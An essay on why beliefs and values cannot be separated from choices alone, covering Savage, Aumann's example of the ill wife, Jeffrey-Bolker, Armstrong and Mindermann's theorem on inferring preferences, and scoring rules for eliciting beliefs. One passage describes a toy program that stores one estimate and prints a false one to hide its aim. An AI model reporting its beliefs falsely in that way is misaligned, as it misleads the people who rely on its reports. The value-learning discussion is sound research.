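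Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) infers beliefs from choices without using the neutral coin. If someone would rather win 100 dollars on rain than on dry weather, Savage infers that she thinks rain is more likely. An observer can turn these comparisons into numerical probabilities by comparing bets on ever finer events. Two of Savage's postulates keep the results consistent. One requires that someone who prefers more money to less also prefers it given any event that affects her choices. The other requires that the event she would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.

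An observer can in principle test both postulates, since they concern preferences, but they don't establish that a dollar is worth the same to a person in every state. Suppose a dollar is worth 1 to Nora in any weather, while Ruth values it at 2.5 in rain and 0.625 when it is dry. Both women satisfy the postulates, and an observer using Savage's method would conclude that both put the chance of rain at 0.5, which is true of Nora but not of Ruth. The postulates guarantee that an observer can describe a person's choices with a utility that ignores the state, but that description may still be false. Baccelli calls the assumption that a dollar's worth is the same in every state "a metaphysical commitment of sorts", because no preference could confirm it.

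### The man whose wife is ill

The economist Robert Aumann objected to Savage's method in a private letter, printed in 1987 as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. In his now-standard example, Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her, and an observer tries to infer from Mr. Smith's bets how likely he thinks she is to survive. But he may value money differently if she dies.

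Baccelli works through four ways it might. In all four, winning x dollars is worth x to Mr. Smith if his wife lives.

Suppose a cautious husband values a prize of x at x if his wife lives but at only √x if she dies, and he thinks the two outcomes equally likely. For a prize of 100, he would rather bet on an event that has a one-in-ten chance and can happen only if she lives (0.1 × 100 = 10) than on her death (0.5 × 10 = 5). For a prize of 9, he would rather bet on her death (1.5 against 0.9). His bets seem to contradict each other about which event is more likely, though his beliefs are coherent. An ascetic husband would give up worldly things if his wife died, and money would become a burden to him, so he would rather bet on something impossible than on her death.

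Each of these husbands violates one of Savage's postulates, so an observer would at least know that something was wrong. The other two husbands satisfy all the postulates. A devastated husband would no longer care about money if his wife died, so he bets nothing on her death even if he thinks it as likely as not. Savage's method then gives her death a probability of zero. A downhearted husband would enjoy everything half as much if she died. If he thinks the odds are even, each dollar has a weight of 0.5 if she lives and 0.25 if she dies, and the observer concludes that he gives her a two-thirds chance of survival. In Baccelli's version of the example, the husband is a surgeon who knows the procedure, so Mrs. Smith might decide to have the operation because of that figure.

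Savage replied that such examples misdescribe what Mr. Smith stands to receive. "$50 and the operation has succeeded" and "$50 and the operation has failed" are different consequences, so their utilities may differ even if utility doesn't depend on the state. This reply removes the contradiction but creates a serious problem. Savage's method compares acts that give the same consequence in every state, so Mr. Smith must now rank an act that gives him "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even where the operation fails. Baccelli also objects that the redescription rules out state-dependent utility by definition. Insurance economists, for example, need to be able to express their routine assumption that the value of money depends on a person's health.

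Even without illness or grief, the beliefs an observer infers from someone's choices can depend on the prize. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed this in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) with an example about currencies. In a simplified version, a dollar will buy 100 yen next month if the yen is strong and 150 if it is weak. A trader is indifferent between a ticket that pays a dollar if the yen is strong and one that pays a dollar if it is weak. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, she thinks they are equally likely. But in yen, the first ticket pays 100 and the second pays 150. If a yen is worth the same to her in both cases, she must put the chance of a strong yen at 0.6, since 0.6 × 100 = 0.4 × 150. An observer who assumes the dollar's value to her is constant and one who assumes the yen's is would therefore infer different beliefs from the same choices.

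There are ways around this, but they need other evidence. Jacques Drèze studied people who can influence the event, because what someone does to bring about a state is some evidence of how they value it. The method must also account for the archer who misses on purpose because missing earns money, and it doesn't help with Mr. Smith, who has no influence on the operation.

Karni and David Schmeidler would instead ask Mr. Smith to rank imaginary lotteries over combined outcomes, such as an even chance of "$50 and the operation has succeeded" or "nothing and the operation has failed". Because the probabilities are given, his ranking depends only on his utilities, which an observer can then use to work out his beliefs from his ordinary bets. This works for the cautious, ascetic and downhearted husbands. For the devastated one, it at least shows that he ignores bets on his wife's death because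 he wouldn't care about the money, not because he thinks her death impossible. However, Mr. Smith already has a belief about the operation, so he can't actually choose between lotteries that presuppose other beliefs. He can only say how he would rank them. Baccelli concludes that any complete solution must go beyond choices in this way. For most predictions of behaviour, though, the product of probability and utility is enough, so there is no need to separate the two.

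### Ranking the news

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the main theorem, drops the division between states and prizes, so nobody has to imagine a successful operation in a state where it failed. Instead, a person ranks propositions by how much she would welcome the news that they were true. The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. But in this theory, preferences fix neither probability nor utility uniquely. In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott classes the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms as enough to guarantee that at least one pair of probability and utility fits the person's preferences, but not enough, without additions, to guarantee that only one does.

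For example, an employee is waiting to hear whether she will be promoted, left where she is or dismissed. She may think the three equally likely and give them utilities of 1, 0 and −1, in that order. Or she may be more hopeful but dread dismissal more, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 and utilities of 2/3, 0 and −2. The value she puts on each piece of news would be as follows.

| News | If she thinks all three equally likely | If she is hopeful but dreads dismissal |
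|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 1 | 0.67 |
| Promotion or no change | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| No change | 0 | 0 |
| Promotion or dismissal | 0 | 0 |
| No change or dismissal | −0.5 | −0.67 |
| Dismissal | −1 | −2 |

The numbers differ but the order is the same, so her preferences don't show which description is right. If we set the utility of hearing nothing at zero, the rule connecting the two is

p′(A) = p(A)(1 + c·u(A))

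u′(A) = u(A) / (1 + c·u(A))

with c = 0.5 in this case. Any c that keeps every probability positive gives another pair that fits. Only if utility had no upper or lower limit would the probabilities be unique, because any c other than zero would then make some of them negative.

Unlike the rescaling that turned Nora into Ruth, this one makes events more or less probable according to how much the person wants them. *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* credits Vladimir Nesov with an explanation of why this works. Adding 1 to the first set of utilities gives 2, 1 and 0, and multiplying each by its probability of 1/3 gives 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which add up to one and so look like probabilities. Nesov's point is that two such probability functions can represent a person's preferences as well as a probability and a utility can, and that once the two are mixed, nobody can tell which was the belief. The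 hopeful employee's probabilities are halfway between 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, 1/3, 0.

The post asks why people divide their preferences into beliefs and values the way they do. One comment suggests that evolution may have favoured shared starting beliefs and moved the differences between people into their values, because people could then pass on conclusions without passing on all their evidence. If so, the division may depend as much on how people communicate as on how they choose.

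### Presuming that people are reasonable

In everyday life we would quickly make up our minds about Mr. Smith, because we assume that he knows roughly what other surgeons know and that he loves his wife. The philosophers David Lewis and Donald Davidson both built assumptions like these into their accounts of what it is to interpret someone.

Lewis imagined working out the beliefs and desires of a man called Karl from the physical facts about him. In the 1974 version, as Elliott explains it, the interpreter follows two principles. Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reason for what he does, and they should be roughly the ones he ought to have, given the life he has led. Lewis conjectured that if an interpretation satisfied both principles perfectly, no other would. He offered no proof, and said that if the conjecture failed, some constraint must be missing. If several interpretations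 did equally well, he held that there was no fact about which was correct.

In his later writings, Lewis requires an interpretation to fit both how a person behaves now and how he would behave after any course of evidence. Nora's pair and Ruth's both pass this demanding test, because evidence changes their choices in the same way. Lewis expected fit alone to leave a great deal undetermined, so he added presumptions about what people are apt to believe and want. For instance, a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible.

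Such presumptions rule out the more extreme explanations of why someone carries an umbrella. A woman who put the chance of rain at one in a thousand would make Nora's choices only if she gained 2,000 from carrying an umbrella in the rain, and few people feel that strongly about rain. But if the only evidence is a grey sky, 0.5 and 0.2 are both sensible estimates, and so is 0.4, which would go with a gain of 5 and a loss of 0.83. None of these estimates requires peculiar tastes, so the presumption of reasonableness leaves a range of possible pairs of beliefs and values, with no way to choose among them.

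It works better when the evidence clearly supports one belief. If half of all patients survive the operation and Mr. Smith knows this, an interpreter can assume he puts the chance of survival at 0.5 and conclude from his bets that money would be worth half as much to him if his wife died. But the 0.5 comes from hospital records, not from his choices. The interpreter has assumed that his beliefs are accurate, much as economists do when they assume rational expectations. It works less well for Alice's hand, because she could reasonably trust either the odds or Bob's confidence, and she could just as plausibly want money as want Bob.

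Davidson's presumption is that an interpreter and the people he interprets broadly share beliefs. Ellis, in *Thinking about Thinking about Thinking about Thinking (about Poker)*, explains it with a people who say "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. A visitor can guess that the word means "rabbit" only by assuming that the speakers also believe a rabbit is there. What people say depends on both what they mean and what they believe, so an interpreter has to assume broad agreement before he can detect any disagreement.

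Ellis applies this to professional poker players, who read one another by assuming a lot of common knowledge, such as which hands people like to raise with and what a run of low cards suggests. These assumptions fail against a novice, which may be why experts sometimes do badly against beginners. If Alice is a novice and an observer assumes she reads the table as a professional would, the observer could get her belief wrong and therefore misjudge her values.

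Lewis also allowed that the best interpretation of one person might be mistaken. He thought of beliefs as inner states, identified by the role they typically play in human beings. So Karl could believe he was a fool even if the neatest account of his behaviour left that belief out. On this view, someone like Ruth really could put the chance of rain at 0.2 even if everything she did made sense without that belief.

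### What a truthful answer would add

Choices can at best determine the product of probability and utility in each state, up to a common scale. For the umbrella, the products are 2 in rain and −0.5 when it is dry. If its owner truthfully says that she puts the chance of rain at 0.5, dividing by the probabilities gives a gain of 4 and a loss of 1. If she says 0.2, the gain is 10 and the loss is 0.625. Her answer gives the relative size of a unit of utility in different states, the a(s) in Karni's rule. With ten states, the observer needs nine probabilities, since the tenth follows from the rest.

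The employee waiting for news needs to give only one probability, because the pairs of probabilities and utilities that fit her preferences differ only in a single number, c. If she puts the chance of dismissal at one in three, c is 0 and her utilities are 1, 0 and −1. If she says one in six, they are 2/3, 0 and −2. Asking her the chance of no change would not help, because it is one in three in both cases. The question has to be about news she would be glad or sorry to hear.

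Economists often pay people for accurate answers, but this could bring the problem back, since the payment may itself be worth more in some states than in others. An answer can also leave part of what a person values unknown. If the devastated husband says his wife has an even chance of living, his refusal to bet on her death shows that money would mean nothing to him if she died, but if he says she is certain to live, his bets show nothing about what he would want without her.

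Even a complete and truthful account of Mr. Smith's beliefs, combined with all his bets, would not show how much he wants his wife to live. Adding a thousand units of utility to every outcome in which she survives changes none of his bets, because no bet affects her survival. To learn how much he values her survival, an observer would have to see him make a choice that affects it, and would again need to know his beliefs. If he pays 20,000 dollars for a surgeon who he thinks will raise her chances from 0.5 to 0.6, her survival is worth at least roughly 200,000 dollars to him. If he thinks the surgeon will raise them to 0.9, the same payment shows only that it is worth at least 50,000.

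## Is an answer about beliefs anything more than further behaviour?

Telling someone what you believe is an action, like calling a bet or buying an umbrella. If we can't separate a person's beliefs from their values by observing their other choices, it isn't obvious why observing what they say should help. The usual solution is to assume that people speak truthfully and choose what they think is best. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer who assumes nothing about how rational a person is can learn nothing about that person's values, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

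### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with two functions. One is a reward function R, which gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The other is a planner p, the process that turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, good and bad, including biases, forgetfulness, short-sightedness and false beliefs. A planner and a reward are compatible with a person's policy π if

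p(R) = π

Suppose Alice and Bob are playing poker, and she always calls when she has glimpsed a weak hand in his cards and always folds when she has glimpsed a straight flush. If her planner picks the best action for her goals, she wants money. But if it picks the worst action for her goals, she wants Bob's favour and is very bad at getting it. Both pairs of planner and goals are compatible with everything she does.

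The paper's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the policy. If Alice had this planner, she would play the same way whether she wanted money, Bob's favour or world peace. A person's behaviour therefore doesn't narrow down the reward, and it rules out only the planners that can't produce the policy from any reward.

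We can check this by counting. Alice can call or fold in each of two situations, weak cards and the straight flush, so she has four possible policies. If her reward is either money or Bob's favour, a planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward, which gives 16 planners and 32 planner-reward pairs. Once the observer knows her policy, eight pairs remain, four for each reward. If we add a third situation, in which someone asks Alice whether she expects to win and she says yes or no, there are eight policies, 64 planners and 128 pairs, of which 16 are compatible with what she does and says. With her answer included, the observer can eliminate seven eighths of the pairs instead of three quarters, but the remaining pairs are still split evenly between the two rewards.

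Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with two milder kinds of ambiguity. The choice of scale and zero point is harmless and can be left unresolved. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer can watch a person behave optimally in enough different environments. Neither ignoring the problem nor observing more environments works here, because a planner can be irrational in every environment.

### Why the simplest explanation may be a bad one

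It would be strange to explain Alice's play in a poker hand by saying that she always does the worst thing for her own goals, and we might hope that a preference for simple explanations would rule this out. Scientists prefer simple theories for a similar reason, since infinitely many complicated ones fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

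They then construct three explanations, which they call degenerate, that fit any policy whatsoever.

| Planner | Reward | What this implies about Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and follows the policy | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the policy prescribes, 0 for anything else | She wants only to do exactly what she does |
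| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the policy prescribes, 0 for anything else | She dislikes everything she does, and does it for that reason |

Given the policy, each of the three rows of the table takes only a few more instructions to write down. Any compatible pair already contains the policy, because applying the planner to the reward produces it. So if the shortest compatible pair takes a million bits to write down and the extra instructions take a hundred, none of the three rows needs more than 1,000,100 bits.

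There is also a reversed version of every explanation. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with a reward what p would do with its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

Suppose we sensibly explain Alice's behaviour by saying that she wants money and pursues it with ordinary human clumsiness. We could also say that she wants to lose money and pursues that goal with exactly the opposite of ordinary human clumsiness. This reversed account predicts the same behaviour and is longer by at most a couple of minus signs.

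The couple of minus signs that distinguish the reversed account from the sensible one could matter. In the standard way of turning simplicity into probability, each additional bit halves an explanation's weight, so ten extra bits would make the reversed account about a thousand times less likely. But which account needs the extra bits depends on the programming language. "Pick the highest" is no shorter than "pick the lowest", and "gain money" is no shorter than "lose money". Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character and all the others are enormously long, but its designer would already have to know the sensible explanation.

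One repair they also consider is to penalise explanations for their running time as well as their length. The first row of the table is unaffected, because it takes no longer to run than the policy itself. The other two seem slower because the planner has to run the policy once for every available action, but a planner with access to the reward's program can detect the trick and run the policy only once. Another repair requires the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated. This excludes all three rows, but not a mixture that uses the first row in some situations and the second in others.

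The paper is less conclusive about whether the sensible explanation is more complicated than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, because it must specify exactly how biased people are and when. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would include the size of every such effect. It would also need a position on what is rational where people disagree. Some participants in a study by Slovic and Tversky changed their minds about this when they heard an argument.

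This shows that the sensible explanation is long. But human behaviour is complicated, so any description of the policy must also be long, and the sensible explanation might still be the shortest one. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it isn't. The argument from the reversed explanation doesn't depend on that conjecture, because even if the sensible explanation were the simplest, the reversed one would be about as simple.

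### What the mistake could cost

In the earlier example, the software is about to play Alice's next hand with a 0.9 chance of winning. Calling is worth 260 to her if she wants money and −260 if she wants Bob's favour, and folding is worth nothing. The software's regret is how far it falls short of the best it could have done for her. If it calls, its regret is 0 if she wants money and 260 if she wants Bob's favour. If it folds, its regret is 260 if she wants money and 0 if she wants Bob's favour. Tossing a coin gives an average regret of 130 whichever she wants. No strategy has a lower worst case, because the average regrets for the two possibilities always add up to 260.

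The same holds for any reward and its opposite. Whatever policy an assistant follows, its regret under R plus its regret under −R equals the gap between the best and worst results possible under R. At least one of the two must be half the gap or more. Choosing the R with the largest gap gives the general bound, in which π is now the assistant's policy:

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

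Armstrong and Mindermann take this result from Everitt and colleagues (2017), who studied machines that receive a corrupted version of their reward. An assistant that can't rule out any reward therefore can't guarantee that it will do less than half as badly as the worst possible assistant. It can expect to do much better than this worst case if it has some reason to think that Alice probably wants money, but it can't get that reason from Alice's behaviour alone.

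### Where an answer about beliefs fits in

A policy includes what a person would say, so asking Alice about Bob's cards reveals a part of her policy that is new to the observer. Suppose she says he has nothing, and calls. The obvious explanation is that she wants money, believes what she said and made the best choice. But she may want Bob's favour, believe what she said and have made the worst choice. Or she may want Bob's favour, have lied about his cards and called because she expected to lose. The theorem guarantees that explanations like the last two always exist, however many questions the observer asks.

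The belief-value pairs in the poker table are a special case of planner-reward pairs. For each belief b, there is a planner that picks whatever has the highest expected reward according to b. Each row of the table uses one of these planners. By considering only these planners, the observer rules out the possibility that Alice deliberately or helplessly does the worst thing. Assuming that she reports her belief truthfully rules out the possibility that she expects to lose. The observer needs both assumptions to infer from her answer that she wants money.

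The hand is a natural example of the reversal in the theorem, because Alice's best choice reverses under either motive when her estimate of her chance of winning crosses one in four. A change of belief therefore has the same effect as negating the planner. But an observer can change her belief by showing her Bob's cards, and there is no equivalent way to make an unknown planner rational.

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumption" for an assumption about how values relate to behaviour that observing the behaviour can't establish. They compare the need for one to David Hume's argument that facts about what is don't imply anything about what ought to be. For a question about beliefs, the assumption has to connect what a person says to what they believe, and what they believe to what they do. It can be fairly weak, for example that Alice chooses the better action more often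 than the worse one.

In terms of probability, the observer needs to know how likely Alice's behaviour would be if she had a given reward:

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

This cannot be calculated until the observer assigns a probability P(p) to each planner. Suppose the observer starts out thinking that money and Bob's favour are equally likely motives, and accepts Alice's statement that she expects to win. The observer is 95 percent sure that she picks the better action for her goals four times in five, and allows a 5 percent chance that she picks it only one time in five. If she calls once, the probability that she wants money rises to 77 percent. If she says the same thing and calls in ten such hands, it rises to 95 percent, which is the limit however many more she calls. After those ten hands, an observer who was certain that she usually chose well would put the odds that she wants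 money at more than a million to one. An observer who thought the two planners equally likely would still consider the two motives equally likely.

So after hearing Alice's answer about her beliefs, an observer can be no more confident about her values than they already were that she generally acts in her own interests. If she might be lying, her answer is even weaker evidence about her values.

### Looking inside Alice

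The theorem applies to an observer who knows only what a person does. Armstrong's main response is that two minds can behave identically but work differently, so looking inside them may show which values they have. An appendix to the paper illustrates this with two short programs for playing Alice's hand. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the estimate is above 0.5. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if the estimate is below 0.5. If the cards suggest a chance of 0.99 and Bob's confidence suggests 0.1, both programs call, the first apparently to win and the second to lose.

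Armstrong's other program, which mixes the two estimates, gives a weight of a to the cards and 1 − a to Bob's manner. With the same figures, its estimate is

0.99a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.89a

This is above 0.5 whenever a is more than about 0.45. A program that calls when the estimate is high will therefore call at any weight above that value, and one with the inequality reversed will call at any weight below it. So a call is compatible with every weight except the borderline one, as long as the inequality has the right direction for that weight.

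If the program also prints its estimate on request, we can ask it what it believes. If it prints 0.8 and then calls, it calls on high estimates, so it seems to be playing to win. This is the commenter's proposal applied to a machine, and it works as long as the program prints the number it actually uses.

Suppose a program stores the number 0.1, calls because the number is below 0.5, and prints 0.9 when asked for its chance of winning. Its code subtracts the stored number from 1 before printing the result. If the stored number is its estimate of the chance of winning, the program wants to lose and lies about its chances. If the number is its estimate of the chance of losing, the program wants to win and tells the truth. The code is the same in both cases, and a brain doesn't even have named variables to suggest which interpretation is right.

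Armstrong's test can help to decide between these readings by checking whether the number becomes more accurate as Bob reveals his cards. We must also assume that a number which tracks the truth in this way is a belief about it. Few people would dispute this, and it is a much weaker assumption than that Alice is rational.

Values can be harder to infer than beliefs, even when the whole program is visible. Armstrong's earlier post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent whose complete program is to keep pressing one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then to keep pressing another. Perhaps the agent always wanted to press the first button, and flipping the switch is like coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it always wanted to press the second, and the switch freed it from a tiresome obligation. Or perhaps the switch changes which button it enjoys pressing. A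 commenter replied that the agent has no values, any more than a retractable pen does. Armstrong answered that many human values are like this too, swayed by things that may or may not be relevant to them.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, later asked Armstrong whether even a perfect model of someone's brain would help without a function to extract the person's beliefs, preferences and biases from it. He guessed that Armstrong would say no.

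### Are shared assumptions any easier to find?

People interpret one another every day without examining the inner workings of anyone's mind. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong attributes this to shared assumptions. People tend to agree, for instance, about when someone is angry and that drink makes people less rational. He therefore proposed extracting these assumptions from people and giving them to a machine, instead of trying to derive them from first principles.

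A commenter asked why it should be easier to learn how people infer each other's values than to learn the values themselves. Armstrong replied that the assumptions people use to make these inferences would be more useful to learn, because they would apply to everyone, whereas learning one person's values doesn't tell you anyone else's. He also thought these assumptions were part of what "human values" means. The commenter accepted that this might save work but did not see how it made the problem easier. To discover how Alice interprets Bob, a machine has to interpret Alice, and the theorem applies to her interpretations as much as to how she plays poker. People can also be wrong about each other, so a machine that copied their judgements would copy their mistakes.

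Armstrong conceded that the assumptions were no easier to extract than the preferences, but denied that either task was hopeless. He proposed starting with what he called proto-preferences. People often form a mental model of a situation, real or imagined, and label some of its possible outcomes as better or worse. A proto-preference is the model together with the label. Asking people about their beliefs is therefore asking for the model, and the label still has to be found. The definition avoids the theorem by referring to what happens inside a person's head. But Armstrong acknowledged that saying these labels correspond to what the person really wants requires a normative assumption.

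He also hoped the definition would show when to distrust other methods. If a statement is useful because it describes someone's mental model, it stops being useful when that person has a reason to describe the model falsely. The same test would apply to answers about beliefs.

The commenter found this more specific but still had doubts. One was that someone has to decide which models and labels in a brain belong to its owner. When Alice imagines what Bob is thinking, her brain contains a model of Bob, including his beliefs, likes and dislikes, which a machine should not mistake for hers. The commenter also predicted that most neuroscientists would say they could not find such models and labels in a brain and did not expect to within ten years. Armstrong agreed that neuroscience was, for now, mainly at the science-fiction end of his proposal. The commenter nonetheless called it the approach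 to value learning they were most optimistic about.

I think the commenter was right that moving the problem from values to assumptions does not solve it.

The people who build a machine to learn what people value can usually interpret each other well enough, and they can write down some of their assumptions without first inferring them from anyone's brain.

### How much this matters for ordinary people

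Armstrong granted in *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* that the theorem "feels somewhat abstract", since it relies on fully anti-rational agents and preferences that nobody would take seriously. A completely reversed Alice would want to be cold, hungry and poor, and would always fail to be any of them. The theorem proves that Alice's behaviour can't rule out this possibility, but it doesn't make the possibility any more likely, and an observer loses nothing by assuming it is false.

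A commenter under *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* compared the problem to baldness. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but we can usually tell whether he is. Similarly, a man can know that he went to the shop to buy milk, even though someone could invent a theory in which he hates milk and went for another reason. This is a good defence of everyday judgement, but it is less help to a programmer, because a machine has no such judgement until someone supplies it.

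The theorem matters more in ordinary life when two sensible assumptions conflict. Suppose a man pays 2 dollars for a lottery ticket with a one in 50 million chance of winning 10 million dollars, which makes it worth 20 cents on average. If he says his chance is one in a million, he has overestimated it and may want only money, since the ticket would be worth 10 dollars at those odds. If he gives the correct odds, he may enjoy the daydream enough to pay the other 1.80 dollars for it, or he may know the odds but not think about them when he buys the ticket. Both explanations are plausible, and we can't tell from his answer which is right.

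Sometimes it is more sensible to assume that people made a mistake than that they acted rationally on their stated beliefs. The people who would pay more for chocolate after thinking about a high social security number would presumably say, if asked, that the number had no bearing on how good the chocolate was. If we believe them and assume that they maximise expected utility, we have to conclude that thinking of a high number makes them value chocolate more. Most people would instead call the higher offer a mistake.

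## When do people have reason to state their beliefs truthfully?

Armstrong expected Alice to mislead people about both Bob and the cards. Admitting that she fancies Bob may spoil her chances with him, and explaining how she reads a hand helps her future opponents. She might even tell the truth because she expects nobody to believe it. An observer can learn from her answer only by considering what she would say under each explanation of her behaviour.

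Suppose she has called, and two explanations remain, equally likely. Either she wants money and expects to win, or she wants Bob's favour and expects to lose. Asked about her hand, the money-seeking Alice says "I am ahead" with probability 0.9, and the Alice who wants Bob's favour says it with probability s. If the observer hears those words, the probability that she wants money is

0.9 / (0.9 + s)

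If the Alice who wants Bob's favour is usually honest, s might be 0.1, and the probability is 0.9. But she has a good reason to lie, because admitting that she called while expecting to lose would reveal that she wants his favour. If she lies nine times in ten, s is 0.9 and the probability is 0.5, the same as before the observer asked.

An answer is informative only if the remaining belief-value pairs would lead to different answers. Honesty can make the answers differ, but so can predictable lying. If the observer knew that Alice always lied about her hand, whatever she wanted, "I am behind" would show that she wants money. Observers rarely know this much about how someone lies, so they look for situations in which the person has a reason to be truthful.

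People sometimes already have a reason to state their beliefs truthfully. Suppose software will play a card player's next hand for her, and it asks her in private what she believed during the last one. A false answer could make it play against her interests. People have a reason to lie when they would gain from misleading the listener. Suppose a homeowner asks a roofer for the probability that her roof will leak, and will replace it if he says 0.5 or more. If he would make 1,000 dollars from the job, he has a reason to say at least 0.5 whatever he believes.

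### Paying for accuracy

Economists and forecasters often pay people according to how accurate their stated probabilities turn out to be. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *Eliciting Probabilities*, credit the best-known method, the quadratic rule, to Brier in 1950. A person reports a probability r that it will rain. She receives 1 − (1 − r)² dollars if it rains and 1 − r² dollars if it doesn't. If she really believes the probability is p, her expected payment is

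p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)(1 − r²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

Only the last term depends on her report, and it is zero when r = p. Any other report lowers her expected payment by the square of the difference between r and p. If she believes the probability is 0.8, she expects to earn 84 cents by reporting 0.8, 83 cents by reporting 0.7 and 75 cents by reporting 0.5. A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true belief always gives the highest expected payment.

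Under this rule, a small lie lowers the expected payment only slightly, so it is hard to make the payments outweigh someone's other interests. Suppose the homeowner multiplies the payments by M. If the roofer believes 0.4, saying 0.5 costs him 0.01M on average and earns him the 1,000 dollars, so he tells the truth only if M is above 100,000. If he believes 0.49, M has to be above 10 million. It would be cheaper to promise him 1,000 dollars if she keeps the old roof and then score his forecast as usual. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for experts who have a stake in the listener's decision. But to cancel the roofer's stake, the homeowner has to know how much the job is worth to him, and an observer trying to learn someone's values may not know this.

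The quadratic rule also requires people to care only about the average payment. Someone who dislikes risk will move her report towards 0.5, which guarantees her 75 cents. If she values each payment at its square root, for instance, she will report a belief of 0.8 as about 0.74. One remedy is to pay her in chances of winning a fixed prize, such as an 84 percent chance of 8 dollars instead of 84 cents. However much she dislikes risk, she then does best by maximising her overall chance of winning, which she does by reporting her true belief. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance*, present this as a general way to get honest opinions from people whose attitude to risk is unknown.

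*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) adjusts the payments to suit the person instead. If we know how she would distort her report under one scoring rule, we can design a second that pays her, for each belief she reports, what her best report given that belief would have earned under the first. She then has no reason to distort her report. The paper assumes that both she and whoever designs the payments know how risk-averse she is.

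### If a dollar is worth more in the rain

Now suppose a dollar is worth w times as much to her in rain as in dry weather. Under the quadratic rule, her best report becomes

r = pw / (pw + 1 − p)

If she thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, and money is worth twice as much to her in rain, she reports a 2/3 chance of rain. She would report the same if she believed the chance was 2/3 and valued money equally in all weather, or if she believed it was 4/5 and valued money half as much in rain. The observer wanted her belief in order to work out her values, but can't recover the belief from her report without knowing w, which is one of her values.

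Nora and Ruth, who always make the same choices, would both report 0.5, although Ruth believes the probability is 0.2. An observer who took both reports at face value would conclude that Ruth minds getting wet no more than Nora does.

As *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) explains, a scoring rule is formally a menu of bets, one for each possible report. Paying in chances of a prize doesn't ensure truthful reports, because the prize, like money, may be worth more in some states than in others.

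Studies of political beliefs could run into this problem. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* describes an economist who asks Democrats and Republicans who will win the next election, to test whether people believe what they would like to be true. Suppose a Democrat thinks the race is even but would enjoy a dollar 50 percent more if her party won. She would report a 60 percent chance of victory, and the economist might mistake this for wishful thinking.

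Edi Karni and Zvi Safra discuss this problem in *The impossibility of experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities* (1996). No other payment rule would work for both Nora and Ruth, because any rule that pays according to the report and the weather offers them the same set of bets. Since they rank all bets in the same order, they will choose the same report, which can't be true for both.

Two later papers proposed ways around this problem. Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent*, designed an experiment for people like Ruth. Jaffray and Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable*, considered people who already have a hidden stake in the event, such as a farmer whose income depends on rain. Their first method, like Karni's experiment, assumes that there are limits to how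 much better or worse off money can make someone. A huge prize then takes the farmer close to the upper limit and a huge loss takes her close to the lower one, whatever her harvest. The difference between winning and losing is almost the same in rain as in dry weather, so her bets reveal her probabilities. But the stakes have to be enormous or imaginary. Their other method works out the hidden stake from the farmer's earlier choices. It would not help with Mr. Smith, because he stands to lose his wife, not money.

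### Asking about something else

Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, suggests asking people about a related event in which they have no stake. In his example, an illness has paralysed a woman's husband, and money is worth more to her if he recovers and can enjoy it with her. She is indifferent to an insurance policy that costs 10,000 dollars and pays 100,000 if he stays paralysed. If we assumed that a dollar was worth the same to her in both cases, we would wrongly conclude that she gives him a 90 percent chance of recovery.

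Now suppose the husband enters a clinical trial in which he is equally likely to receive a new drug or a placebo. A researcher asks his wife how likely it is that he had the drug if he recovers, and how likely it is if he doesn't. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which treatment he received, so a scoring rule should work for both questions. She answers 0.8 and 0.4. Let x be her overall probability that he recovers. Her answers have to fit the even chance that he gets the drug:

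0.8x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.5

This gives x = 0.25, so the probability that he gets the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Half of patients get the placebo, so she gives him a 10 percent chance of recovery if he gets it. If she thinks the placebo does nothing, this must also be the chance she would have given him without the trial.

She believes the insurance will gain her 90,000 dollars with probability 0.9 and cost her 10,000 with probability 0.1. If she is indifferent to it, we can infer from this belief that she values a dollar 81 times as much if he recovers as if he doesn't.

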